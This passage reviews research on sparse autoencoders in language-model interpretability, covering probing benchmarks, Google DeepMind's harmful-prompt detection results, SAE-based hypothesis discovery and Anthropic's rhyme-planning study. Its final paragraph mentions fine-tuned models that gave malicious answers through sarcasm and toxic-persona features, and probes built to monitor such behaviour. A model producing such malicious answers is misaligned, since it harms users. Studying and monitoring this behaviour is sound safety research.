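In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review the most important tests. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and on SAE features of the same activations. The features gave no advantage overall, or when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. AxBench, the steering benchmark, also tested whether methods could detect 500 concepts in text. Four simpler methods did better than SAEs, including ordinary classifiers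 and asking a language model.

In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure on a practical problem, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes on this task, which included prompts unlike those in the training examples. The team announced in March 2025 that it would make SAE research a lower priority.

The result about scarce examples doesn't necessarily contradict the Sonnet study, where the probes also had very few examples to learn from, because the studies tested different abilities. Kantamneni and colleagues measured how accurately a classifier sorts texts, while Templeton and colleagues looked at whether a person could interpret a direction and whether steering with it worked. A probe can sort texts well by using a mixture of clues that a person can't interpret.

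Peng and colleagues argue that these negative results all come from tasks where the researcher names the concept at the start. Someone who already wants to detect basketball players or make a model talk about baseball has many good tools. A classifier trained on the original activations also has all the information in the SAE's features, plus whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are most useful when the researcher is trying to find out what the concept is, because a dictionary offers a long but manageable list of candidates that nobody had to think of beforehand.

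A 2025 study led by Movva looked for properties of news headlines that predict how many people click on them. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected features that predicted clicks and had a language model label them. The candidate properties included being about protests and asking how to do something. This approach produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, grouping headlines by topic or counting phrases, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

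Another example comes from Anthropic's work on how Claude writes rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model had written any of the next line, which it then ended with "rabbit". Interventions supported the conclusion that the model had planned the rhyme. Peng and colleagues note that a feature for animals in general would not have revealed this, so the discovery depended on how specific the feature was.

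By the same argument, a flawed feature can still be useful for discovery. Suppose a feature fires on only 40% of headlines about protests. It would miss most of them as a detector, but it could still give a researcher the idea that protests might matter. The researcher can then label all the headlines without the SAE and test the idea directly, so a misleading feature wastes some time but need not lead to a false conclusion. Low sensitivity, absorption and poor recurrence therefore matter less in this kind of work than in a monitoring system that depends on the feature every day.

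The evidence for the positive half of the argument is weaker than that for the negative half. The main study compared SAEs with other ways of finding hypotheses, but Movva co-wrote both that study and the position paper. The rhyming study made no such comparison. The most direct recent comparison of discovery methods, the 2026 retest of Jiang and colleagues' method described earlier, did not clearly favor SAEs.

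Peng and colleagues acknowledge two objections. Some researchers think the most important problems involve known concepts, such as stopping a model from flattering its users, in which case an advantage at discovery matters little. Others think it is too soon to give up on using sparse autoencoders for control, since better ways of choosing features have already improved steering.

The first objection is weaker for safety work when nobody has named the problem yet. Wang and colleagues already knew that their fine-tuned models gave malicious answers, but they did not know that features for sarcasm and a toxic persona would be involved. A developer who has found such features could build an ordinary probe for the same behaviour and use it to monitor the model.
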